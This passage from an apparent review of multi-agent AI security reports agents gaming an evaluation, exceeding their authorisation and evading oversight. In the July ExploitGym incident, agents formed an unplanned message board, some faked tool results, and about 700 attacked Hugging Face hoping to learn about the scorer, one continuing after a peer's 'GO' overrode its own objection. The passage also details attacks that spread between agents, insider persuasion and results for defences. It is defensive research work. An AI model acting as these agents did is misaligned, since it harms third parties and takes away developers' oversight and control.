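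Assistants varied widely around this average. In these simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected no others, while the most infectious 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. One file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. Clearing an assistant's memory therefore doesn't end an outbreak if infected files are still in use.

These results show what a determined attacker could achieve under favourable conditions. The researchers tuned the attack to each model, which took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a similar search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost. At that point, the attack was reaching a second assistant in about 20% of runs. The main attack also needed the outside service, so blocking unknown web addresses would have stopped it.

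Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) found more resistance in *Mind Viruses* when the content was openly harmful. They tested teams of six programming agents and instructed one agent in each team to spread an idea through direct messages. The idea that AI should dominate humans spread among agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Harmless ideas, such as a love of whales, spread more easily, including among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5.

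Far fewer agents adopted an idea when the infected agent could reach the rest of the team only through one other agent. A brief warning in the agents' instructions made them almost immune. In separate tests with long chains of agents, some ideas changed as they spread. For example, a message about American dominance turned into one about the software the agents ran on. A filter that looked for the original claim would miss the later version.

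The two studies differ partly because of what the attacker wanted to spread. The goals in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ranged from a preference for a soft drink to running an attacker's software. A model that resists an openly extreme idea might still accept a more ordinary request.

### Persuasion by a member of the group

An attacker can also do harm without getting other agents to pass anything on. Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained a malicious agent to persuade three honest ones. The malicious agent took part as a normal group member, had seen records of earlier discussions, and knew the honest agents' instructions. The honest agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a recent but small model.

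In one test, the honest agents had to agree on a position on a line within ten rounds. The insider lowered the share of games that ended in agreement from 45.8% to 14.0%. In the other, the agents debated multiple-choice questions over three rounds, and the insider lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 68.9% to 25.4%, compared with 42.8% under the strongest earlier attack. These figures exclude the insider's own answers, so the damage came entirely from its influence on the others.

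The honest agents had answered alone before reading the insider's arguments. In *MADBench*, honest agents that also answered alone first rarely switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The models and tasks differed, but the new result suggests that answering alone first gives little protection against an insider trained to persuade.

A language model that monitored the debates identified the insider in only 13.0% of them, and it wrongly accused an agent in 20.5% of the debates without an attacker. Its accusations would therefore have been of little use to a developer.

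Even with more time, the agents reached agreement less often when the insider took part. In groups of four honest agents, 64.4% of games without an attacker ended in agreement within 50 rounds, compared with 35.0% of games with the insider.

The insider's effect depended on whom it could reach. At the centre of a star, it reduced agreement from 24.1% to 1.8%. When it was at the edge of a star with a stubborn agent in the centre, agreement rose from 80.4% to 88.1%. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (2026) describes a star with a less stubborn centre, where five honest agents began with the right answer and an attacker at the edge argued for a wrong one. The central agent was the first to switch, after one round. A central agent that rarely changes its answer can therefore block an attack from the edge, but it would also block a correction.

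The insider worked against several other models without further training. It reduced agreement among Qwen2.5-32B agents from 95.5% to 20.7%, but only from 94.1% to 75.3% among Gemma-3-12B agents. Ju and colleagues didn't test the largest current models, which may be harder to persuade.

### Trust in a colleague's message

In most of these attacks, the harmful content reached its target in a message from another agent in the system. Liang and colleagues conclude that agents accept such messages without checking them independently. *When Coordination Becomes a Threat* (2026) exploits the same weakness to attack robots controlled by language models. A robot may reject an unsafe request from outside but accept the same content when it arrives as a planner's feedback or a message from another robot.

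This trust has limits, because the receivers responded to the content of messages as well as the apparent sender. When He and colleagues made their attacker's messages more persuasive, the attack's success rate in causing wrong biology answers in the tree rose from 19.5% to 40.7%. A direct test of trust would give agents the same text from a colleague and from a stranger, but none of the message attacks on software agents described here included that comparison.

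*On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that messages between agents usually lack cryptographic authentication, so an injected instruction can look like a legitimate task. Authentication would help against an attacker who alters messages in transit, but not against an insider.

More capable models may also check other agents less. *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026) found that the more capable models it tested reduced their checks on a teammate with a good record by roughly 60% to 85%, while smaller models showed little or no change. After a single failure, agents checked more again. If the payer in the invoice system behaved this way, it would check the checker's notes least after a long run of correct ones. An attacker who took over the checker at that point would have the best chance of getting a false note accepted.

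## Tests of filters and other defences on messages

Suppose an attacker has taken over the checker in the invoice system, and the checker writes to the payer: "Priya has confirmed the new bank details by phone. You can pay the 4,200 invoice." The note is false, but it is short, comes from the right agent and contains what the payer expects to read. Researchers have tested defences that examine a message's content, sender, route or underlying sources, and most of these defences would let the note through.

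### Content filters between agents

A content filter scores how suspicious each message looks and blocks those that score too high. This works on text that looks wrong by itself, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions. The checker's note contains nothing like that, so a filter that reads only the note can't tell it from a true one.

*MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) compared its own system with eight other defences on six sets of attacks. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Terra with some of these defences. In ACIArena, harmful instructions spread between agents. AgentLeak tests for leaks of private data, and ASB attacks a single agent that uses tools. A defence kept ordinary performance if its score on harmless tasks stayed within the margin of error of the unprotected system's score.

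| Defence | ACIArena | AgentLeak | ASB | All six sets | Kept ordinary performance overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 23.1% | 44.6% | 27.1% | – |
| LlamaFirewall | 22.7% | 21.6% | 19.6% | 22.1% | Yes |
| ToolSafe | 22.2% | 13.4% | 4.3% | 10.6% | No |
| FIDES | 1.2% | 0.0% | 39.3% | 8.2% | No |
| MAS-Guard | 11.0% | 5.0% | 13.2% | 4.8% | Yes |

LlamaFirewall is a content filter that looks for injected instructions, departures from the task and unsafe code. Nearly all of its improvement came from the single-agent attacks in ASB, and it made little difference to attacks that spread between agents. Only one other of the eight existing defences kept ordinary performance. That defence restates the agent's task in the prompt, and it lowered the overall rate only to 26.3%. More than half of the attacks targeted single agents, so the overall rates are also less informative about messages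 between agents than they seem.

Kachuee and colleagues built a system with checks inside each agent and on the messages between agents. The checks inside the agents hardly affected ACIArena attacks, which still succeeded 23.8% of the time. Adding a model that compared each message with a written description of the agent's role lowered this to 12.0%. Rules that software can test without a model, such as permitted routes and formats, lowered the overall rate only from 27.1% to 26.4% by themselves. In one test, a request about a quiz for one student grew into a request for every student's records. The route and format were valid, and only the comparison with the agent's role stopped it.

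A filter therefore seems to need information about each agent's role. The comparison may favour the new system, though, because a model wrote the system's role descriptions after reading sample tasks from the benchmarks used in the comparison. The attacks also came from existing test sets, so none were designed to get around the role descriptions.

### Sanitising at an agent's boundary

A sanitiser checks text as it enters or leaves an agent. The one Paul and Nandy (2026) tested in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* checks whether a message has the expected format, contains instructions where there should be only data, or is too long. The checker's false note would probably pass all three tests.

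Paul and Nandy tried this and three other defences on a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They used 14 kinds of injection with 50 attack texts each. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded, grouped by how the attack entered or spread.

| Defence | User's request | Tools and documents | Messages between agents | Cascades through the coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
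| Warnings in prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signing with provenance | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Sanitising | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Limits on each agent's tools | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Traffic detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Sanitising cut indirect injection, which arrives through tools and documents, from 86 of 200 attempts to 19. It didn't reduce injection between agents at all, even though every agent had a sanitiser at its boundary. This is probably because agents have to send each other instructions to do their work, so a classifier that looks for instructions can't easily tell good messages from bad ones.

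The sanitiser added 12 milliseconds per message and had a false alarm rate of 2.3%. If that rate applies to each message and the errors are independent, a task with 15 messages has about a 30% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.977¹⁵). Paul and Nandy didn't report how the defences affected performance on ordinary tasks.

There are other reasons to treat these percentages as rough. The three models date from 2024, and Paul and Nandy reported the highest success rate among them for each kind of attack. They refined the attack texts until the texts got past the warnings in the agents' prompts, but did not adapt them to the four defences. They acknowledge this and cite a review in which adaptive attackers beat leading defences more than 85% of the time. They also give the success rate against all four defences as 4.2%, but their figures for the four groups average 3.2% when weighted by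 the number of attacks.

### Signatures and provenance

To sign a message, the sender's software combines the text with a private key that only the sender holds. The receiver checks the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the text. In the six-agent study, each message also carried a provenance record listing its author, its task and the agents that had contributed earlier. Agents quarantined unsigned messages. Injection between agents fell from 31% to 2.8%, and signing added only 3 milliseconds per message.

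A valid signature doesn't make a compromised sender honest. The checker still has its key, so its false note gets a valid signature.

This makes the drop to 2.8% hard to explain. One of the four attacks in that group was a manipulative reply from a compromised agent, which would normally have a valid signature. Paul and Nandy argue that injected instructions can't forge a signature, but no forgery is needed if the instructions cause an agent to write the message itself. Another of the four attacks floods the receiver's context window with long replies. Paul and Nandy don't include it among the attacks they say signing prevents, and it succeeded 28% of the time without signing. If signing had no effect on it, the average for the four attacks couldn't be below 7%.

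The provenance records may explain much of the result, or the test may have delivered some injected messages without signatures. Until someone tests these possibilities separately, the study is better evidence that signing stops outsiders who insert or alter messages than that it stops compromised agents. Signing the original requirements, as in the handoff experiments, has a similar limit, because the software also signs a list that is already wrong.

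Provenance can help against a compromised sender if the receiver acts on it. Hu and colleagues propose labelling information with the verified source of the message that carried it. The label stays with the information in the agent's memory and carries over to any conclusions the agent draws from it. Before a protected action, the agent checks whether the labels permit it. In the invoice system, the payer's software could detect that the supposed confirmation came from the checker and the supplier's email, with no record from Priya.

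### Detecting unusual traffic

A traffic detector learns or receives a map of who normally writes to whom. It flags messages to unexpected agents, unusual volumes or content, and steps in the wrong order. It might flag an invoice that the coordinator sent straight to the payer without asking the checker. The false note, however, goes from the usual sender to the usual receiver at the usual point in the task, so its route and timing would not trigger a flag.

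In the six-agent study, the detector lowered the success rate of cascading attacks, which use the coordinator to spread harm through the system, from 28% to 4.5%. This is an 84% relative fall in successful attacks, which Paul and Nandy misdescribe as catching 84% of attempts. Without the detector, 108 of the 150 attempts failed, and the figures don't show how many of those it would have flagged. The detector lowered the success rate of injection between agents only from 31% to 24%.

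The study gives no false alarm rate for the detector, which matters because agents that choose their own routes may often send unusual but harmless messages. The detector runs alongside the agents, so it doesn't delay them. But as with the parallel checks described earlier, the payer might transfer the money before the alarm arrives.

### Scoring agents and comparing answers

Another approach is to give less weight to agents with a poor record. In the system by Ebrahimi and colleagues, described earlier for its results with a majority of attackers, each agent starts with a credibility score such as 0.5. After every question, the system updates the score:

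new score = old score × (1 + η × contribution × reward)

The reward runs from −1 for a bad team answer to 1 for a good one. The contribution measures how much the agent influenced that answer, and η sets how fast scores change. With η = 0.2 and a contribution of 0.5, one bad answer lowers the score from 0.5 to 0.45, and ten in a row lower it to about 0.17. Eight good answers in a row would raise it from 0.5 to the maximum of 1.

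Measuring each agent's contribution is difficult. If agents work separately, the system can compare the results of every possible subgroup with and without each agent. Once agents talk to each other, removing one would change what the others write, so a judge model estimates the contributions from the discussion instead.

The score describes past behaviour, so an attacker who takes over a reliable checker inherits its high score, and the first false note gets full weight. The method also needs quick feedback. Ebrahimi and colleagues used questions that a judge model could mark immediately, while a company might not discover a misdirected payment for weeks. Their agents were small models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and their attackers followed instructions to introduce subtle errors. Scoring raised accuracy in nearly every reported combination of model, task and topology, but lowered it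 by 7 points in one.

*Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (Wang, Chen and Gong, 2026) describes an alternative in which several agents answer the same subtask and the system chooses the answer closest in meaning to a sufficiently large group of the others. The method keeps no record of agents' reputations, so an attacker can't gain from a good one. It withstood every attack tested, including attacks adapted to it, while attacks on other ways of combining answers succeeded up to 100% of the time.

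This method requires most of the agents to be honest, so it offers no assurance in a team like the one Ebrahimi and colleagues tested, where three of the five members were attackers. It also needs several agents doing the same job. A company could run three checkers instead of one, but all three might make the same mistake, as with a majority vote.

### Following untrusted data through messages

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and restricts what the labelled data can affect. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) describes two such systems. CaMeL separates the agent's plan from the outside data the agent handles, and FIDES enforces labels for secrecy and trustworthiness while the agent runs.

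In the tests by Kachuee and colleagues, FIDES put references to untrusted text in the planning model's context instead of the text itself. This stopped nearly all the ACIArena attacks and the leaks, with no clear loss of ordinary performance on those two sets. But attacks on a single agent's tools still succeeded 39.3% of the time, and performance across all six sets fell too far.

Data is harder to track through a language model than through an ordinary program. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that untrusted text can influence an agent's reasoning without being copied into its output. The text can also stay in memory and affect a much later task. As a precaution, a system could label everything the agent writes after reading untrusted text, but this leads to what *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion, where every piece of data eventually carries every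 label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. The payer can't avoid this by refusing all untrusted data, because every invoice comes from outside the company.

Dai, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *SafeFlow*, use a language model to assign labels and fixed rules to decide what labelled data may do. In their example, a user asks the system to read a configuration file, extract an access token and email it to an outside address. SafeFlow handles the request as follows:

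1. It labels the request as involving sensitive data, a credential and an external message.
2. One agent reads the file, another rewrites the content and a third drafts the email. The labels pass from each agent to the next.
3. The software holds the email before it goes out and reconstructs the path behind it.
4. The path leads from a credential to an outside address, which the rules forbid, so the software discards the email.

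Each step could look acceptable by itself. A model can't remove a label by giving an explanation. The software releases a held action only if the task requires it, its target is authorised and no rule forbids the path.

In 440 harmful workflows, SafeFlow lowered the attack success rate from 69.3% to 12.7%, while the best of three other defences lowered it to 27.5%. Dai and colleagues also tested attacks designed to hide the labels, split the evidence between agents or disguise the target. These succeeded 22.7% of the time on average against SafeFlow, compared with 85.9% without a defence. Attacks succeeded 25.4% of the time when SafeFlow could use only the evidence at each step, compared with 12.4% when it could use the full path.

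SafeFlow added an average of 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow. False alarms affected 4.6% to 7.2% of harmless tasks, depending on the benchmark, and the share of tasks completed fell by 4 to 5 percentage points. The system also depends on complete records. If the software doesn't record the connection between reading a file and sending an email, SafeFlow treats them as unrelated and may release the email. If the record of a permission is missing, SafeFlow may hold a legitimate email. An outside agent that shares only its final answers couldn't supply the records SafeFlow needs.

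Its default set of seven labels has none for payments. A larger set of 14 includes a rule that a transfer needs an authorised account and amount. With the larger set, the attack success rate fell to 8.9%, while the average false alarm rate rose from 5.9% to 7.4%. In the invoice system, such a rule would hold the transfer to the new account until the company had authorised it, regardless of the checker's note.

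### Choosing which links to check

Checking every message takes time and causes false alarms, and a developer may be unable to put filters on a full cut of the network. *MESA* ranks the links so that the developer can check the most important ones first. The ranking doesn't need data from attacks.

The method ranks the links between agents on eight measures and averages the ranks with equal weights. Six of the measures come from the network diagram. They include how many of the shortest routes between agents use a link and whether messages could take another route. Links between well-connected agents rank lower, because those agents have more opportunities to compare information. The other two measures come from trial runs on ordinary tasks, and show how much the system's accuracy falls when the link is removed and when its messages are replaced with empty filler.

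The researchers tested the ranking with the single-link attacks described earlier, on a simulated customer service team running on small models. Each agent held part of the information needed to decide on refunds and repairs. A detector on the checked links compared each message with the receiver's other evidence and replaced unsupported claims with neutral text.

| Links checked | Attacks prevented | Accuracy without an attack |
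|---|---|---|
| 20%, chosen at random | 14.0% | 97.4% |
| 20%, ranked highest by MESA | 32.2% | 93.3% |
| All | 34.0% | 90.9% |

Checking the top fifth of the links prevented almost as many attacks as checking all of them, with less harm to ordinary work. But about two thirds of the attacks succeeded even when the detector read every message. A better detector would therefore help more than checking more than the top fifth of the links.

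The ranking is less useful when agents all have the same information, as in a debate, because they can correct a false message wherever it enters. An attacker can also use the ranking. In tests on three sparse networks, the defender checked two links and the attacker corrupted three. Attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time when the attacker knew the ranking, but 58.3% when it also knew which links the defender had chosen. Picking two of the top four links at random before each run lowered the 58.3% rate to 47.8% but raised the 9.2% rate to 12.8%. Randomising the choice seems worthwhile, but the unchecked links still need protection.

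### Filters with and without a history

*Agents Under Siege* (Shahroz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that filters that read messages one at a time can miss harmful content split across several. *From Shield to Target* (2026) found that attackers can also make filters stall.

A filter with access to earlier messages should have an advantage against content divided across messages, as the running total did in the spending-cap example. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared filters with and without a history in teams of GPT-5.4 agents that fixed faults in shared code. A smaller model, GPT-5 Nano, scored each action from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and the software blocked actions that scored at or above a threshold. One filter received only the current action, while the other also received all of the same agent's earlier actions. In the attack shown in the table, a single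 compromised agent tried to add a security flaw. Each condition had 50 tasks.

| Filter | Threshold | Attack success | Wrongly blocked actions in harmless tasks | Faults fixed in harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72% | 0 | 55.5% |
| No history | 0.5 | 12% | 27 | 52.0% |
| No history | 0.8 | 20% | 10 | 58.0% |
| No history | 0.9 | 30% | 3 | 59.5% |
| With history | 0.5 | 12% | 31 | 57.5% |
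| With history | 0.8 | 24% | 5 | 55.0% |
| With history | 0.9 | 32% | 4 | 59.5% |

The history made no clear difference. At a threshold of 0.8, it cut false alarms from 10 to 5, but two more attacks succeeded. At 0.5, it produced slightly more false alarms. The threshold affected the results more than the choice of filter did.

Neither filter helped when two agents colluded on a flaw that existed only once their changes were combined. The attack succeeded 30% of the time without a filter, 30% with the filter that had no history and 34% with the one that did. The filter with history failed partly because it kept a separate history for each agent, so it never checked the two halves of the flaw together. The experiment didn't test a filter with a joint history of both agents. The results from SafeFlow suggest that evidence from other agents can help, but that system looked for paths between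 labelled data and actions, and Dai and colleagues didn't test it on this kind of collusion.

Hagag and colleagues tested the defences against fixed attacks and warn that this probably makes the defences look better than they are. An attacker who could see which actions the filter blocked might learn to stay below its threshold.

False alarms did little harm to the programming work. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter without a history blocked at least one legitimate action in 14 of the 50 harmless tasks, but the agents recovered by trying another approach. This persistence could be dangerous in a payment system, because an agent that tries another approach after a false alarm may also do so after a correct one.

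Another defence in the same study used a separate model without tools to summarise every tool result before the working agent read it, much like the order-invariant summaries tested against delayed delivery. This defence had a clearer drawback, because the summaries lost useful detail and lowered the share of faults fixed by 9.2 percentage points even when nobody attacked. The compromised agent still succeeded 48% of the time.

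Delay can also reduce performance. In another test by Hagag and colleagues, agents divided up software tasks, and the filter without a history used so much of the time limit that the agents got only about 40% of their turns, so the researchers had to exclude those results. *QuadSentinel* (2025) found that three guard systems increased an agent's running time by about 33%, 62% and 124%.

A filter that rereads the full history at each step has more to read than one that checks only the newest message. If an agent writes 20 messages of equal length, the filter with the history reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 messages in total, compared with 20 for the other. In the invoice system, the best place for a filter with a history is probably the payment tool, where it would run once per transfer and could read the notes of every agent involved. A delay of a few seconds would matter little there.

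## Reports from agent systems in use

A filter can only inspect channels that the developer knows about. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged messages through a channel that nobody had planned, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The evaluation organisation METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI gave its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

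### The message board of July 2026

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, the agent is told about a flaw in a program and has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

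The agents installed software from a shared service that didn't keep its users' activity separate. Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible left a one-line request for help there. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and by the end of 13 July the total was over 70,000 messages and files. On 11 July, most of the activity turned to Hugging Face, where agents hoped to learn how ExploitGym scored their work. METR counted 533 agents that had been on this message board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them soon joined it.

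Most of the agents in the evaluation never posted on the board, and those that did were usually looking for a way around a task they couldn't solve. The result therefore doesn't mean that nine in ten agents would join such an attack.

Agents had been leaving each other notes on a shared service since 12 May, when one asked others for a missing file during a training run. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service after an outage, which incidentally erased the notes. But by 8 July, agents had started two new message boards, and the agent that started the larger one didn't know about the other.

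Warnings about the board also didn't reach the people who needed them. An OpenAI team saw message board activity in late May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), responders traced a security alert to an improvised board on 27 June, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know how much the agents were communicating.

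### What agents could do with a shared board

An agent that works alone can't pass on its findings when its run ends. Ten hours after the first message, a new agent joined the board. It had the same task as the board's founder but a much larger budget, and the founder sent it a file of notes. The founder had written in the notes that it had already inspected some source code, so the new agent decided not to check that code itself. The new agent then sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. METR sampled 30 agents at random, and 9 of them had received work that traced back to the new agent.

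The board also let agents run new kinds of experiments. An agent's run ends when it submits an answer, so it can't normally learn how the scorer works. Some agents arranged for information about the scoring to reach the board after they had submitted. Others gave up their own chance of success to test something risky. When one agent didn't return from such a test, others soon posted a warning not to repeat it. Agents in separate runs would each have had to make the mistake themselves. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone.

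Errors also spread through the board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flags, but they kept looking for other methods for days because they believed the scorer would check their logs and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Some had found this rule in published material about ExploitGym and shared it on the board. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not do this, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. The attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores. METR found it difficult to tell how much the coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them.

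### Order, delay and identity on the board

The board began as a list of short messages, with no rules about order, ownership or identity. The agents added their own conventions within days.

| Problem | What agents introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Messages were mixed with other entries | A prefix, "zz", that put messages at the top of the list | Agents used it consistently |
| The list became too long | Mailboxes for individual agents | The first stayed empty, but a later version spread |
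| Agents interfered with each other's work | Owners, holds and vetoes | Agents often followed them, but not always |
| One agent could post under another's name | Signed messages | At least 19 agents published keys and sent 429 signed messages |

The prefix worked because the agents' usual tool listed entries in reverse alphabetical order. By the evening of 9 July, the main list had grown to 14 megabytes, or about 3.5 million tokens at four characters per token. An agent couldn't easily read it all, so a message's position affected whether anybody saw it. Mailboxes reduced this problem by giving each agent a shorter list to read.

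Agents could veto a step only if they objected in time. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came. A time-out that treats silence as approval lets a step go ahead even if an agent that would have objected is too busy to see the proposal. In another case, an agent wanted to replace a missing file that belonged to an unresponsive colleague. It looked up how long others had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and then replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked it.

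Deadlines could also lead an agent to override its own objections. In a case OpenAI describes, an agent paused because it recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the message as authorisation and continued. The second agent had no authority to give permission, but nothing on the board distinguished its message from a legitimate instruction.

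Agents also sometimes restrained each other through the board. One asked the others whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, noting that this might count as social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). Another agent vetoed the email, and the first one accepted the decision. A few agents refused to take part in the attack. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

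Signatures were added last, on 13 July, after an agent accidentally posted under another agent's name, which triggered an action. The published keys didn't show who had first claimed a name, and at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

### What the logs can establish

METR had unusually good evidence for a report on a real incident. Its investigators read the board's messages alongside about 1,300 agent transcripts, which included the models' written reasoning. They could trace a message from its writer to the agents that read it and see how those agents responded. They also checked which agents had written 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity.

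The investigators had only six days on site, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on Sol, and the rest ran on an unreleased research model that METR couldn't query. Sol made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, so its summaries may make the agents seem better coordinated or less deceptive than they were. Agents also faked some tool results in about 7% of the transcripts, although the cases METR found were small tests.

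The logs are strong evidence that an unplanned channel appeared and that agents changed their behaviour after reading it. They can't isolate the effect of order or delay, because many things changed at once, including the number of agents, their remaining budgets and what they had already discovered. For example, METR could see that nobody objected within 40 seconds, but not whether somebody would have objected within ten minutes.

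To measure the board's own effect, OpenAI would have to rerun the same tasks with and without it. In a similar but smaller experiment, *Colosseum* (2026) found that most models tended to collude when given a secret channel. After the incident, OpenAI tested a different factor, the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. Running agents with these could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. The same unplanned channel might therefore be much less dangerous in a system with those protections.

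### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is isolating its test environments more strictly and has restricted their internet access. Software must now monitor the models' written reasoning in all reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful behaviour) and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. This software didn't run on the July evaluations. Serious alerts now go directly to researchers and security staff, who should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

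According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have raised an alarm more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. This may overstate how well the monitors would detect future incidents, because OpenAI used its knowledge of this one to improve them.

OpenAI is also building training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This is harder than teaching them to ignore other agents, because OpenAI trains and deploys some systems in which agents delegate work and communicate through an approved collaboration tool. It believes the unauthorised messages began when models applied their collaboration training more widely. A model therefore has to learn which channels it may use, as well as how to cooperate.

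A label on messages from the approved tool could help, as long as other agents can't forge it. But experiments by Ye and colleagues suggest that a model may respond more to the style of a message than to its label, so the software that carries out actions should also check whether an instruction came through an approved channel.

Teaching agents to distrust instructions would address only part of the problem. METR had Sol classify why 100 agents joined the attack during its busiest hour. Sol found that 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it, while only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. METR didn't check these classifications carefully, but they suggest that many agents joined because of what they had learned from the board, without being ordered to. OpenAI's plan to train models to stay within their original task, and to stop when the task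 seems impossible, may therefore matter more than teaching them to reject orders.

### Messages on a German wiki

Agents can form a message board outside a company's internal software. On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen reported that agents had communicated through DSEWiki, a little-used German wiki for software developers. Willison (2026) summarised their timeline in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. The first test edits appeared on 11 May, a human moderator began deleting pages on 2 June, and agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

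The wiki's records show what the agents posted, but their purpose and circumstances require more inference.

| What the records show | What people inferred |
|---|---|
| About half the usernames suggested a link to OpenAI | OpenAI's agents wrote the posts |
| Posts shared answers and referred to a time limit | The agents had a timed web search task and wanted help finishing it |
| Agents made backup pages with names beginning "ZZZ" while a moderator deleted pages alphabetically | They wanted to preserve their messages |
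| Edits stopped on 22 June | OpenAI shut the agents down |

OpenAI confirmed the first inference the day after the report, acknowledging that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The explanation for the backup pages is well supported, because one post warned readers about the alphabetical deletions and directed them to a backup, but the reason given for the shutdown is a guess.

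Accounts of the task differ. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) described it as probably a test of hacking ability. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the researchers describing a web search task in which agents should have been able to read the internet but not write to it. The shared answers fit the second description better. If that description is correct, agents can start a message board during ordinary work that does not encourage hacking.

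The number of agents is also uncertain, because an agent could use several names or share one with other agents. The wiki researchers reported about 18,000 posts, while their published dataset contains 14,666 edits under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. They had only public posts, whereas METR could match most names to transcripts.

The lack of transcripts also limits what anyone can say about intent. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that reports based on public data leave out information needed to explain an incident, such as an agent's written reasoning. A post that shares an answer shows that the agent passed on information, but not whether it knew it was breaking a rule or how it found the wiki. Willison suggests that training may have taught the models where to look, but he had no confirmation from OpenAI.

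The "zz" at the start of messages has two possible explanations. METR thought that the founder of the July board might have copied it from an existing entry with a similar name. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, traces it to the earlier wiki, which would suggest that a convention had passed from one group of agents to another. But the prefix protected pages from deletion in alphabetical order on the wiki, while on the July board it moved messages to the top of the list, so agents could have found the two uses independently.

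*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026) reported that volunteers kept finding more sites with signs of agent activity. Later in September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of agents misbehaving, according to *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026). The number of known cases depends on how hard people look and what companies disclose. It can't show how often agents create such channels, because nobody outside the companies knows in how many runs agents had the opportunity.

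### Public forums for agents

Some channels between agents are public by design. Moltbook, a forum modelled on Reddit, opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Within three weeks, it had more than 1.4 million posts and 11.7 million comments in over 17,000 communities. A few very active accounts dominated the discussions, so these totals don't measure how many agents influenced each other.

They also don't show which posts were the agents' own idea. In Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale*, the researcher Michael Riegler describes people manipulating agents on the forum, as well as agents manipulating each other. An agent that promotes a product may be responding to another agent's post or following its owner's instructions.

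Researchers can count a post's comments and votes, but they can't tell from these counts which posts an agent read before it acted, or in what order.

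## Threat surveys and methods for testing communication safety

Unlike the investigators of the July incident, a developer can change one property of the channel at a time before deploying a system. Threat catalogues can help developers choose what to test.

### What a threat catalogue contains

In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) catalogued security threats in response to a request for information from NIST, the US standards agency. They wrote an 86-chapter description of how such systems work, then prompted a language model to suggest what could go wrong with each part, which produced about 1,700 candidate threats. A professional with an NVIDIA certification in agent systems reviewed these, and the final list has 193 main items in nine categories. They had not finished searching for published evidence on each threat.

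Several entries match problems from earlier sections, such as approvals that take effect because nobody answered before a deadline, retries that make a payment twice, and monitoring that doesn't measure delays between agents. Many of the entries about order and delay are in the non-determinism category, which covers behaviour that varies between identical runs.

A survey can list a threat that nobody has measured. Nguyen and colleagues say that their entries are plausible attacks, and that an entry doesn't mean any particular product has the weakness. Some of their numbers are unreliable. One entry gives attack success rates of 11% to 550%, but a success rate can't exceed 100%. Judging by their titles, the five papers it cites are about text generation, speech, video and forged images, so the range has no apparent source and nobody should use it. Another entry, about menus that suggest commands,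 cites unrelated papers on gravity and group theory.

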